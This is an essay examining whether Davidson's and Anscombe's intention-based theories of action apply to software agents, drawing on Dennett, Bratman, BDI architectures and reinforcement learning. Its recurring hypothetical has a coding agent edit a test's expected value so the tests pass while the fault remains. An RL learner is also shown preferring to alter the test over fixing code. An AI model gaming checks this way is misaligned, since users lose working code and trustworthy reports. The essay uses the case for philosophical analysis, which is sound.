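# Whether a theory of action based on human intention is sufficient for artificial agents

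## What theories of action explain and what counts as an artificial agent

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something. Its usual answer appeals to intention. Raising an arm is an action because the person means to raise it, whereas the jerk of a sleeper's arm is only something that happens. Philosophers developed this answer with human beings in mind. Software agents now take an instruction, work out a series of steps and carry them out, sometimes with results that neither the user nor the developer intended. Whether an account of action based on human intention can cover such systems is disputed. Most of the vocabulary for that dispute comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who published her book on intention in 1957, and Donald Davidson, who published his first paper on the subject in 1963.

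### Doing and happening

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes wider and narrower senses of acting. In a very wide sense, a fire acts on the log it burns. In a narrower sense, ants act when they build a nest. In a narrower sense still, people act when they do something intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or making a phone call. The entry then turns to the question from which most philosophers of action start, which is what makes one event an action and another not. If somebody tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may go up, but the sleeper hasn't raised it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it.

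Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onwards, uses a spilled cup of coffee to examine what makes an event an action. If a man spills his coffee on purpose, he acts. If he empties the cup on purpose but thinks it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, although he didn't intend to spill coffee. If someone jogs his hand and the coffee spills, we can still say "he spilled the coffee", but the spilling is not his action. So we can't tell from the verb or the spilled coffee alone whether anyone acted.

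### The standard conception

The man who mistook his coffee for tea emptied his cup intentionally, though he didn't mean to spill coffee. Emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were the same event. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of it under which he did it intentionally, even if other descriptions of it might surprise him.

In the usual example, you come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you do not know is there. On the standard conception of action, alerting the burglar is something you did, even though you only turned on the light intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this conception to Anscombe and Davidson. In a 1963 footnote, Davidson granted that we might not call the unintentional alerting an action, but insisted that it was not separate from flipping the switch. He had dropped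 this reservation by his 1971 essay on agency, where he held that an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, and that sinking it is his action.

Philosophers count the actions in such cases differently. Davidson holds that there is one event with several descriptions. Alvin Goldman, writing in 1970, holds that turning on the light can be one action and alerting the burglar another, and that the alerting counts as an action because an intentional action generated it. On both views, unintentional action depends on intentional action, so a being that never does anything intentionally never acts at all, whatever it brings about. This matters greatly for software, which could then act only if it could do some things intentionally.

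Davidson also adopted Joel Feinberg's idea of an "accordion effect". If a man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which lights a room, which alerts a prowler, we can extend our description of what he did to include each result. Moving his finger is what Davidson called a primitive action, one that the agent does not do by doing something else. He took primitive actions to be bodily movements, in a sense broad enough to include standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing.

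The accordion effect has limits. If a batter hits a ball through a window, the batter broke the window. We also say that the ball broke it, but Davidson read this as shorthand for saying that one event caused another, without attributing agency to the ball. Attributing the action is harder when a second person is involved. If Jones deliberately gets Smith to deliberately shoot Clifford, nobody concludes that Jones shot Clifford, but people may differ over whether Jones killed him.

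The other half of the standard conception concerns reasons. To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that, from the agent's point of view, counts in favour of doing it. Anscombe and the early Davidson held that acting intentionally is the same thing as acting for a reason. Most later philosophers make the weaker claim that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

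None of this explains what it is to act intentionally. Davidson used intention to pick out actions, and he admitted that this was analysing the obscure by means of the more obscure.

### The standard theory

According to the standard theory of action, a person acts intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their behaviour in the right way.

Davidson's 1963 version rests on what he called a primary reason. A primary reason for an action *A* under a description *d* consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property. For example, your reason for flipping a switch is that you want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. Flipping the switch may also alert a burglar. The flipping and the alerting are then one event, but your desire and belief give you no reason for alerting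 the burglar, because a reason applies to an action only under a particular description.

On Davidson's account, the reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action illustrates why with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. For Davidson, the haircut is the real reason because wanting it, and believing he could get it there, caused Larry to go. Critics who deny that reasons are causes need another way to tell the real reason from the idle one.

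The, phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he has not loosened his grip intentionally. Some philosophers reply that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the mental states to keep guiding the movement, so that it would have changed if conditions had changed. The climber's hands would have loosened in the same way even if the rope had been sticky. No solution is generally accepted, and Davidson doubted that a complete analysis was possible.

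A philosopher can accept the standard conception and reject the standard theory, as Anscombe did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she denied that intentions cause the acts that carry them out. Other philosophers explain actions by their goals and deny that such explanations reduce to causal ones. They can answer the question about Larry with the counterfactual that he would have gone for the haircut even without the soda, but not for the soda without the haircut. So if a program has no beliefs or desires that cause its output, it fails the standard theory. Whether it also fails the standard conception depends on whether the causal account of intentional action is correct.

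### Intention and intentionality

Intention takes three forms. A person can intend to finish a job by the end of the month, type with the intention of writing a sentence, or type intentionally. In 1963 Davidson thought his theory needed no mental state of intending, and he treated "the intention with which" someone acts as a way of redescribing the action in terms of its reason. He later changed his mind because a person can intend to do something without having begun it, such as reviewing a book they have not yet opened.

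Most philosophers now take an intention to be a distinct state that commits an agent to a course of action. Michael Bratman, whose 1987 work did much to establish this view, contrasted intentions with desires. I may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but still not go to one. Once I intend to go, I have settled the matter and can plan the rest of my day around the visit.

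As many philosophers use the word, a person can do something "intentionally" without intending to do it. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into a house. In a later version of the case, someone pays him to pump, he learns that the water is poisoned, and he keeps pumping for the money. On this view, he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Unlike the householder in the burglar case, he knows what his action does.

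Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so do a hope, a fear and an intention to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* derives the term from the Latin *tendere*, with the image of a mind aiming at objects as a bow aims arrows, and warns against confusing intentionality with intention. Intentions are one of many kinds of state that have intentionality, and they play a special part in producing action. Spoken words and drawn symbols also have intentionality, since people use them to convey what they think.

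Confusing intentionality with intention would undermine the argument about machines. If a researcher showed that some internal state of a program was about a particular file, that would be evidence of intentionality, but the program might still have no intention to do anything with the file. However, intention does require intentionality. A system with no states about anything could not intend to edit a file, because the intention would have to be about the file.

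### What an artificial agent is

Computer scientists commonly define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through some kind of output, so a thermostat arguably counts. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that this is far from Davidson's concept, which requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions. The dispute about action needs a definition between the two, one that excludes the simplest devices without deciding in advance whether machines have minds. In this sense, an artificial agent is a system built by people, usually software, that selects and carries out steps towards a goal without a person choosing each step. "Selects" means only that several steps were possible and the system's own processing determined which one it took. Philosophers dispute, among other things, whether this is the kind of choosing that people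 do.

Coding agents are a good example. A coding agent consists of a language model, which is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text, and other software that runs the model in a loop. The software passes the user's request to the model, carries out whatever command the model writes, and passes the result back, until the model writes that the job is finished.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program's failing tests pass. A test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the one a programmer expects. The agent reads the files, runs the tests, and finds that a function returns 11 where the test expects 12. It then changes the 12 to 11 in the test file. Every test now passes, but the fault is still in the program. Neither the user, who wanted working code, nor the developer, who trained the agent to help people get working code, wanted this.

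The standard conception can count leaving the fault in place as an action, even though nobody meant it to happen, provided that someone or something intentionally changed the 12 to 11. Leaving the fault in place could then be related to changing the number as alerting the burglar, which nobody meant to do either, is related to turning on the light. The user typed a request intentionally. If the software is like the batter's ball, the accordion effect extends from the typing to the edit, and the user altered the test. If the software is more like Smith with the gun, the effect does not extend so easily. Which comparison fits depends on whether the software does anything intentionally, and the burglar example cannot settle that.

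Systems also differ in how much they do without a person. A script that runs the tests every night is independent only in carrying out a step. A programmer chose the step and the hour, but no one has to be there when it runs. A system is independent in means if it chooses how to reach a goal that someone gave it. The coding agent has this independence, because nobody told it which file to open. A system is independent in ends if it chooses the goal itself. Choosing a sub-goal that serves the user's goal, such as "first find out which test fails", is still a choice of means.

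The edited test shows that means and ends can be hard to tell apart in practice. On one reading, the agent kept the end it was given, passing tests, and chose a bad means to it. On another, the user's end was working code, passing tests were a sign of it, and the agent substituted a different end. The log of commands is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them depends largely on whether an instruction sets a goal by its wording or by what the speaker evidently wants, which people who give each other instructions rarely have to decide.

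### Three senses of "sufficient"

A theory of action can be sufficient for one job and fail at another.

One job of a theory of action is to count all actions as actions and nothing else. The climber is a case where the standard theory counts too much. Critics who think it counts too little often point to simple organisms, which seem to pursue goals without mental states about anything. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers took human intentional action as their model case, and that this has made it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency suggests that defenders can present the theory as an account of intentional agency only and allow that there are other kinds. This protects the theory from the counterexamples, but it could then no longer show that a system without intentions does not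 act. Some philosophers think the theory misclassifies even some of what people do. *Agents and their actions* claims that some human actions are intentional under no description at all.

A theory should also explain actions and help to predict them. Suppose someone locks the test files. If you attribute to the coding agent the goal of a clean test report, you will expect that it may write code that returns 12 for this one test and is wrong everywhere else. If you attribute to it the goal of working code, you will expect a repair. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist position, it is appropriate to attribute the first goal to the system if doing so keeps yielding correct predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think the attribution is justified only if the system has internal states with the right content. The difference matters because a belief and a desire can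 fit behaviour perfectly without having produced it, as Larry's trip to the barber shows. A theory could therefore predict an artificial agent's behaviour well without explaining any of it by Davidson's standard.

The remaining job of a theory of action is to support judgements of responsibility. Davidson remarked that attributing agency to someone typically accuses them, while attributing an intention typically excuses or justifies what they did. *Rational agency* tests theories against the way people talk about action, motivation and responsibility, and concludes that Davidson's account of action sentences fails. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, goes further and argues that agency is not a fact to be discovered, and that when we ask about it we want to know whether the agent is responsible. If he is right, sorting and supporting judgements of responsibility are the same job.

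However, we blame people for some harms they did not intend, which makes a simple link between responsibility and intention hard to believe. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who injures someone by accident. The standard conception can count the injuring as his action because he was driving intentionally, but it can do the same for a sober driver whom nobody blames for a similar accident. The difference is the risk the drunk driver took, which a theory of action cannot account for by itself.

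The borrowing is more contentious with artificial agents. In *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Striano is not convinced that builders and trainers are always responsible for what an algorithm does. By that reasoning, he writes, his parents or schoolteachers would be responsible for his article. But this comparison assumes that software can be responsible for what it does, as an adult author can, and that is an open question. We can find fault with people without settling it. A user who accepts the edited test without reading it may be careless, and so may a developer who released the agent after seeing it do this before, even though neither of them intended the edit.

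## The argument that these theories leave artificial agents out

Nobody told the coding agent to change the 12 to an 11, yet it is natural to say that the agent did it. Four claims about the case each look plausible, and they cannot all be true:

- Every action is intentional under some description.
- The coding agent's editing of the tests is an action.
- No person did it intentionally.
- Software has no intentions.

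### Why the four claims conflict

Every action is intentional under some description, so if the edit was an action, someone or something did it intentionally, whether as "editing the test", "making the tests pass" or something else. No person did, so it must have been the software. But whoever does something intentionally has some intention, and software has none. The edit was therefore not an action.

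The argument needs only that someone who acts intentionally intends something. The man who poisons the household by pumping water for money meets this condition, because he intends to pump even though he does not intend the poisoning. Davidson's 1963 theory had no separate state of intending, but the argument still works if we read "no intentions" as "no beliefs and desires that could give it a reason".

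The claim about persons has to be broad. If the accordion effect extends from the user's typing to the edit, then a person edited the test, and their action was intentional under the description "typing a request".

Each reply to the argument involves giving up one claim. Someone who treats the edit as the user's doing holds that a person did it intentionally. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the role they play, can hold that software has intentions. If the edit merely happened, like the breaking of the window when the ball hits it, it was not an action. Anyone who rejects all these replies has to accept that some actions are not intentional under any description.

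Writers on artificial agents have done little to defend the claim that the edit is an action. Wong (2025) found that they give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents, but assume without argument that these systems can act. In the conference report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) describes a tension between the philosophical meanings of "agent" and its use in computing, where researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. The four claims do not conflict if the edit is an action only in the computing sense and "every action" covers only actions in the philosophers' sense. A critic of the standard conception therefore has to show that the edit is an action in the philosophers' sense, like turning on a light and unlike a ball breaking a window.

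The same premises can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, keep the theory and doubt that artificial agents act. They note that AI agents are not known to have the kind of mental states philosophers have discussed. They infer that it is questionable whether these systems have agency at all, and they write about autonomy instead.

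### Davidson on belief and language

Mitchell and colleagues say only that no software is known to have the relevant states. Davidson argued that anything without language lacks them, and he applied this argument to dogs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he uses an example from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm held that we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

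Davidson supposed that the oak was also the oldest tree nearby. A person could believe that the cat is up the oak without believing that it is up the oldest tree, or the reverse, and we could find out which they believed. It is hard to make sense of asking which the dog believes. It is also doubtful that the dog can believe that anything is a tree, because that takes many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. Intentions depend on beliefs in the same way, so intending to chase a cat up a tree takes many beliefs about cats and trees.

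Davidson admitted that this suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. He argued that there can't be any, because a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs language to have that concept.

Davidson used surprise to argue for the first step. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you will be surprised. To be surprised, you have to recognise that what you believed was false, not just stop believing it, and that recognition is a belief about a belief. He thought that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that no one could have that stock without being open to this kind of surprise.

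The second step starts from the fact that beliefs can be true or false. Whoever has the concept of belief therefore has the idea of a world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Talking to other people is enough to give someone this idea, because two people can only disagree if they are thinking about the same thing and share a concept of truth. Davidson also had to show that nothing else would be enough. He admitted that he did not know how, and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance, because he would need a second position to observe it from. In the analogy, a second speaker provides the second position needed for the idea of objective truth.

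By his own account, the argument has a gap at the step that introduces language. Some interpreters think he meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On that reading, the argument leaves open whether software without language could have beliefs, and implies only that we could not find out.

Roskies points out that philosophers have claimed that only humans have souls, laugh, play or are rational. Davidson expected people to accuse him of the same prejudice, and replied that he was merely describing a feature of certain concepts. In a footnote, he said he "happen[ed] to believe" that only men and women have language, but he kept that belief separate from the argument. He also left open whether the way computers come into being is all that prevents them from being rational. So his argument sets a condition for having beliefs, and we need a further premise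 about who meets it to conclude that only human beings act.

### Software that uses language

Language models challenge the premise that software has no language. Anyone who argues from that premise that software has no intentions must now explain why a model's fluent text does not count as language. Language models are not counterexamples to the claim that belief requires language, since a counterexample would need to have beliefs without language.

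Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, considers Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and to a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the computer gives good answers in English, knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for them, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. The programmer may have connected the words with things and left the computer to handle only the connections between words. In that case the computer doesn't mean anything by its sentences, even though they have a meaning.

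Davidson wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend was a person and would change his mind about what persons can be made of. He objected to Turing's test because the interrogator sees too little. The interrogator has to observe how the computer's words are connected with things that both of them can encounter to find out whether the computer means anything.

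A coding agent lets its user observe some of this. When the agent writes that a function returns 11, the user can run the function, change it, and see whether the agent's report changes too. They share only a world of files and commands, but that is more than Turing's interrogator had. The worry about the programmer also has to change, because nobody specified what the model's words refer to. One could still say that the people who wrote its training text supplied the meaning.

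Marcia Cavell, who introduces Davidson's collection, takes him to require that a thinker have a history of engaging with other people and objects. A newly trained model arguably has no such history. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, replies that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of such exchanges, not that it must already have had them. If that is right, the model's lack of a history is no objection, and what matters is how it can respond to a user and to the files.

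*Rational Animals* also contains a comparison that applies more directly to software. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better way to explain a missile's path than to say that it wants to destroy an airplane. Davidson thought this observer might be justified but would be wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who designed and built it had that desire and the matching belief.

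This account works well for a script that runs tests every night, but less well for the edited test, because neither the developer nor the user wanted a clean test report whether or not the code worked. We can still explain the edit by how the developer trained the model, but that explanation doesn't trace it to a person who wanted what the software seems to want. Davidson also held that a thinking creature must have a wider range of behaviour than a missile has, and a coding agent's range is far wider than a missile's.

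None of this establishes that a coding agent has beliefs, but the language requirement is no longer a quick reason to deny that it has intentions. This is awkward for critics of the standard theory as well as its defenders, because critics who say that software acts without intentions rely on it having none.

### Calls for a wider theory

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, writes that language models do not think, reason or understand, and that they work on the form of texts, not their meaning. Because they succeed anyway, he concludes that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He distinguishes this ability from mere causation by contrasting it with a sea wave, which makes a difference but can't learn to make a better one. ChatGPT's developers, by contrast, improved its answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system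 for better outputs. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, adds that such systems also lack intention. It recommends asking what kind of agency they have rather than whether they "really" think.

Floridi illustrates the lack of understanding with a question he put to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. He asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it gave a foolish reply. Such failures are weak evidence about later models. Floridi's view does not depend on them, since he thinks the successes involve no understanding either. But he then needs a reason for that claim, and describing the method as statistical is a weak one. Striano objects that the separation probably depends on how we define intelligence. Plants can arguably act purposefully and successfully too, and some people call them intelligent because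 they learn from their environment and solve problems. If learning to do better is a mark of intelligence, then ChatGPT differs from the wave in having a small amount of the intelligence that Floridi says it lacks. Wong includes Floridi among the writers who assume that artificial systems can act.

Tomczyk contrasts the intention-based notion of agency with the enactivist one. Enactivists explain cognition by a system's activity in its environment, not by internal representations. For them, an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from within a distinct individual, but the person doesn't regulate it by any norm, so it isn't an action. A system can meet all three conditions without having a mind.

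Tomczyk calls the older notion insufficient for systems that are not simply human beings. She discusses groups and people working with devices, and leaves wholly artificial systems to be treated separately. The coding agent would probably fail her enactivist conditions anyway. She takes them from Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, who also require an agent to maintain itself through metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency notes that under this requirement artificial systems lack even minimal agency. So if we replace intention with these conditions, bacteria count as agents, but the coding agent's editing of the test still does not count as an action.

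Schreiber's *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI* (*Filozofia*, 2024) calls for a "post-anthropocentric" theory that would cover both people and machines. He takes agency to be the ability to influence one's surroundings and bring about effects, intended or not. This definition covers the edit, but it also seems to cover the batter's ball. Schreiber replies that agency is more than causality because it implies authorship, which means being both the cause and the occasion of an effect, and that an author need not be a person. But he offers no test for authorship, so we can't tell why the software would be the author of the edit while the ball would not be the author of the broken window.

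He also concedes in a footnote that his view describes action from the outside more than it explains it. One could use it to trace what coding agents do to a company's software, but it would not help to decide whether the agent edited the test to get a clean report or for some other reason. Davidson's theory answers that kind of question about Larry's trip to the barber.

### Whether a poor fit calls for a replacement

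The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the standard theory can be defended as a theory of only intentional agency and the unintentional actions that derive from it. Philosophers would then not have to replace the theory even if software does act without intentions.

On this defence, "every action is intentional under some description" holds only for actions of the intentional kind, and the edit may be an action of another kind. The four claims then no longer conflict, and the causal account of how beliefs and desires produce intentional actions is unchanged. But the defender gives up the standard conception as a claim about all action, and that concession is a large part of what the critics wanted. Davidson may not have minded, since his formula was about when a person is the agent of an event.

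Intention-based theories can explain some apparent exceptions without adding another kind of action. Larry seems to act when he decides to go to the barber, yet he can hardly have intended beforehand to decide on the barber. Alfred Mele's solution is that Larry intended to settle what to do, so his deciding was intentional under that description. If software has no intentions at all, there is no similar description under which its edit is intentional.

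Mele also defended the theory against the complaint that it leaves out the most distinctively human kind of action. David Velleman argued in 1992 that people can disown the desires that move them, and that the theory therefore fails to include the agent's own participation. Mele answered that the theory is meant to explain what it is to perform an intentional action, so it should not be rejected for failing to explain autonomy or self-control. This is a good reply to Velleman, because a person who acts on a disowned desire still acts intentionally, and philosophers can add an account of autonomy to the theory. The same reply would not work for software that has no intentions, because the theory would give no account of its actions that philosophers could extend.

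Floridi and Tomczyk could both keep Davidson's theory for human intentional action. Floridi describes artificial agency as a new form of agency, and Tomczyk wants an alternative conception of agency for systems that do not qualify for full rights and obligations. Schreiber wants a single theory for people and machines, but Schreiber's view only describes action, so it does not compete with Davidson's, which explains it.

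The defender still has to explain what makes the edit an action at all. If turning on a light and editing the test are both actions, they must share some feature that the breaking of the window lacks, and that feature can't be that a belief and a desire caused them. Without an account of it, calling the edit another kind of action is no more informative than saying it is not an action.

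## The reply that machines can meet the existing conditions

The four claims about the edited test no longer conflict if software can have intentions. In that case, the coding agent changed the 12 to an 11 intentionally, perhaps under the description "getting a clean report". Davidson's theory then doesn't need to be replaced or supplemented with a second kind of action. The reply depends on an account of belief, desire and intention that a machine can satisfy. Its defenders have more than one such account, and a system may have intentions on one but not on another.

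### Ascribing goals to predict behaviour

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and goals if ascribing them reliably predicts and explains what it does. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's, which he often illustrated from 1971 onwards with a chess-playing computer. Someone could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from its program, assuming nothing breaks, which he called the design stance. Both methods are far too slow to use during a game. A player does better to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then looking for its best move. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in ways that this stance reliably predicts.

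People can describe almost anything as having goals, so ascribing a goal has to help us predict something new. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this criterion from Dennett for the lowest grade of goal-directedness and gives the pocket calculator as an example that fails it. We can predict nothing new by saying that the calculator wants to get its sums right, because there is no state that it keeps seeking when something interferes. A chess program that is after the opponent's queen, by contrast, will try another line when the first is blocked. The design stance is even less useful for language models than for chess programs. As the forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out, developers don't write down how a model is to solve a problem, but train it until it finds a way.

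Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the view to coding agents, which often write out a list of steps, follow it, and try something else when a step fails. An interpretivist can easily attribute to such an agent a belief about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the listed steps. Goldstein and Levinstein also name Davidson, alongside Dennett, as a prominent interpretivist, so extending Davidson's theory in this way departs from it less than it may seem to.

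They don't conclude that coding agents have these states. The user supplies the goal, each session starts without any memory of the last, and the model's training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence the agent's behaviour without a clear order of priority. The first point seems a weak objection, since an employee who takes on the boss's goal still intends to reach it. The loss of memory isn't decisive either, because a person with severe amnesia can intend to make tea.

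Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A model may behave very differently if you reword a request slightly, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as many means to one goal. They offer two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry written in an earlier session. Or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the behaviour in all the sessions, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Appealing to a hidden goal is risky, because almost any output might please somebody, so ascribing that goal wouldn't help us predict what the model will do. Treating each session as an agent is enough for the edited test, where we only need to know whether one goal explains what happened between the request and the final report.

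Realists object that a good prediction doesn't show that the ascribed states exist. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast list of sensible exchanges. The intentional stance would predict the machine's replies well, even though it only retrieves them from the list. Facal records a similar objection from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argued that language models behave like agents without having any of the underlying states.

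Dennett gave the example of a chess program designer who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although nothing in the program stated such a rule. Dennett still thought the belief was real, because the pattern in the play was real and an opponent who missed that pattern would play worse. Dung likewise takes minimal goals to be objective patterns of behaviour whose existence does not depend on an interpreter.

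This answers the charge that interpretivists invent goals. But it doesn't obviously satisfy the standard theory, because a pattern in the program's moves isn't clearly a cause of any of them. Interpretivism therefore fits more easily with the standard conception, which leaves open what acting intentionally consists in.

The dispute also bears on whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, that models cannot plausibly have them, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even novel text can inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it, but that this is harder to maintain when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Such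 cases could be explained if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that an interpretivist can ascribe these even to very simple creatures, without supposing that they are conscious or intelligent. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is more confident that models lack intentions or that their outputs have meaning.

### Programs built to keep a plan

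A realist wants to find something inside the system that functions as an intention. Computer scientists have built programs with such a component, which they based on Michael Bratman's account of intention.

In Bratman's planning theory, a person who has decided to see the dentist on Friday starts with an incomplete plan and has to fill in details, such as how to get there, as the day approaches. The person also turns down a lunch that clashes with the appointment and doesn't reconsider the decision every morning. Bratman thought that people need plans partly because they have limited time to think. Computers also have limited time to work out what to do, and in 1988 he and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, published a design for a program that would use plans in this way. Its filter normally discards options incompatible with the current plan, but an override lets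 urgent ones through.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to define such a commitment precisely in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They introduced the problem with a story about a household robot. Its owner asks for a beer, and the robot agrees but then changes its mind and does something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and now it brings the beer even after its owner has said not to bother. After another repair, it fetches the last bottle, smashes it in front of the owner and leaves. Its specification required it to drop a commitment once the goal was impossible, and smashing the last bottle had made the goal impossible.

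Their definition uses the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if:

- it believes that *p* is not true now;
- it has the goal that *p* be true later;
- it will keep this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having the persistent goal of having done it, and of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes a robot that brings the beer by accident. They let a commitment depend on a further condition, such as the owner's wanting a beer, so that the robot can drop the goal if the owner no longer wants one. Their definition also excludes the case of the smashed bottle. An agent's goals hold in every future it has chosen, so the robot can't still have the goal of bringing the beer while choosing a future in which there is none to bring.

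The belief-desire-intention architecture, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed in the early 1990s, implements these ideas in software. The program stores beliefs, goals, a library of plans and a list of the plans it has adopted, which are its intentions. Each plan has a trigger, a series of steps and a condition under which it can be used. Suppose a test fails. The program records this as a belief and searches the library for plans with that trigger. "Repair the function" can be used only if the program is allowed to write to the source file, while "tell the programmer" can always be used. The program selects the repair, adds it to its intentions and carries out the first step. If a step is itself a goal, such as finding the faulty line, the program looks for a plan to achieve it and places that plan on top of the current one. After each step, the program checks for new events,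 drops intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, and repeats the cycle.

In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often a program should reconsider its plans. Their programs scored by reaching targets that appeared and vanished on a simulated grid. Programs that finished each plan before reconsidering did better when the grid changed slowly, and programs that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast. Commitment to a plan, which Bratman had described as a feature of human reasoning, made a measurable difference to a machine's performance.

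A sceptic can reply that a programmer has merely labelled a list "intentions". Drew McDermott mocked this habit in 1976, suggesting that researchers who call a routine "understand" rename it with a meaningless code and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands. A functionalist can accept this challenge because, whatever its name, the list settles what the program does next, excludes conflicting options and lasts until the program has a reason to drop it. Bratman distinguished intention from desire by these functions. The functionalist's case is weaker for beliefs, where Davidson's worry about the programmer applies again. An entry such as "the test has failed" may be about a test only because a programmer chose the words.

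A coding agent built on a language model has no such list unless somebody adds one. It writes its plan as text and rereads it at each step, but nothing in the surrounding software makes the agent keep to it. If the agent does keep to the plan, it does so because the model tends to continue a plan it has been reading. The agent may still have a commitment in Bratman's sense, but establishing this would require observing what it does when a tempting alternative turns up.

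### Learners that look ahead

A reinforcement learning system receives a number, the reward, after each output. It learns to choose the outputs that bring the most reward over a whole run, without anyone writing a plan for it. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that "model-based" systems, which use a model of their environment to look ahead, have a form of agency that we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

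Butlin (2022) describes such a system, R-Max, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. R-Max keeps one table of the expected state after each action in each state, and another of the expected reward in each state. To choose an action, it adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

A simple, hypothetical coding agent gets 10 points for a clean report and nothing otherwise. It has a failing test open and can either change the test, which always produces a clean report, or repair the function, which produces one six times in ten. From its tables, it calculates that changing the test is worth 10 points and repairing the function 6, so it changes the test.

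A "model-free" learner can reach the same choice without storing where its actions lead. In Q-learning, the commonest method of this kind, the system keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action it moves this number some way towards what it has just observed, in proportion to the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

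Here *R* is the reward the learner received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Opening the test file brings no reward, but it leads to a state where a valuable action is available, so the estimate for opening it rises over repeated runs. If we ignore the discount, with enough practice this learner will also have an estimate of 10 for changing the test and 6 for repairing the function.

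The two learners behave differently when someone locks the test file, so that an attempt to change it ends the run with no reward. Once the model-based learner's table includes the lock, changing the test is worth 0, and the learner switches to the repair immediately. The model-free learner has only its stored value of 10 for changing the test. If each failure lowers that value by 10%, it falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9, so the learner fails five times before it tries the repair.

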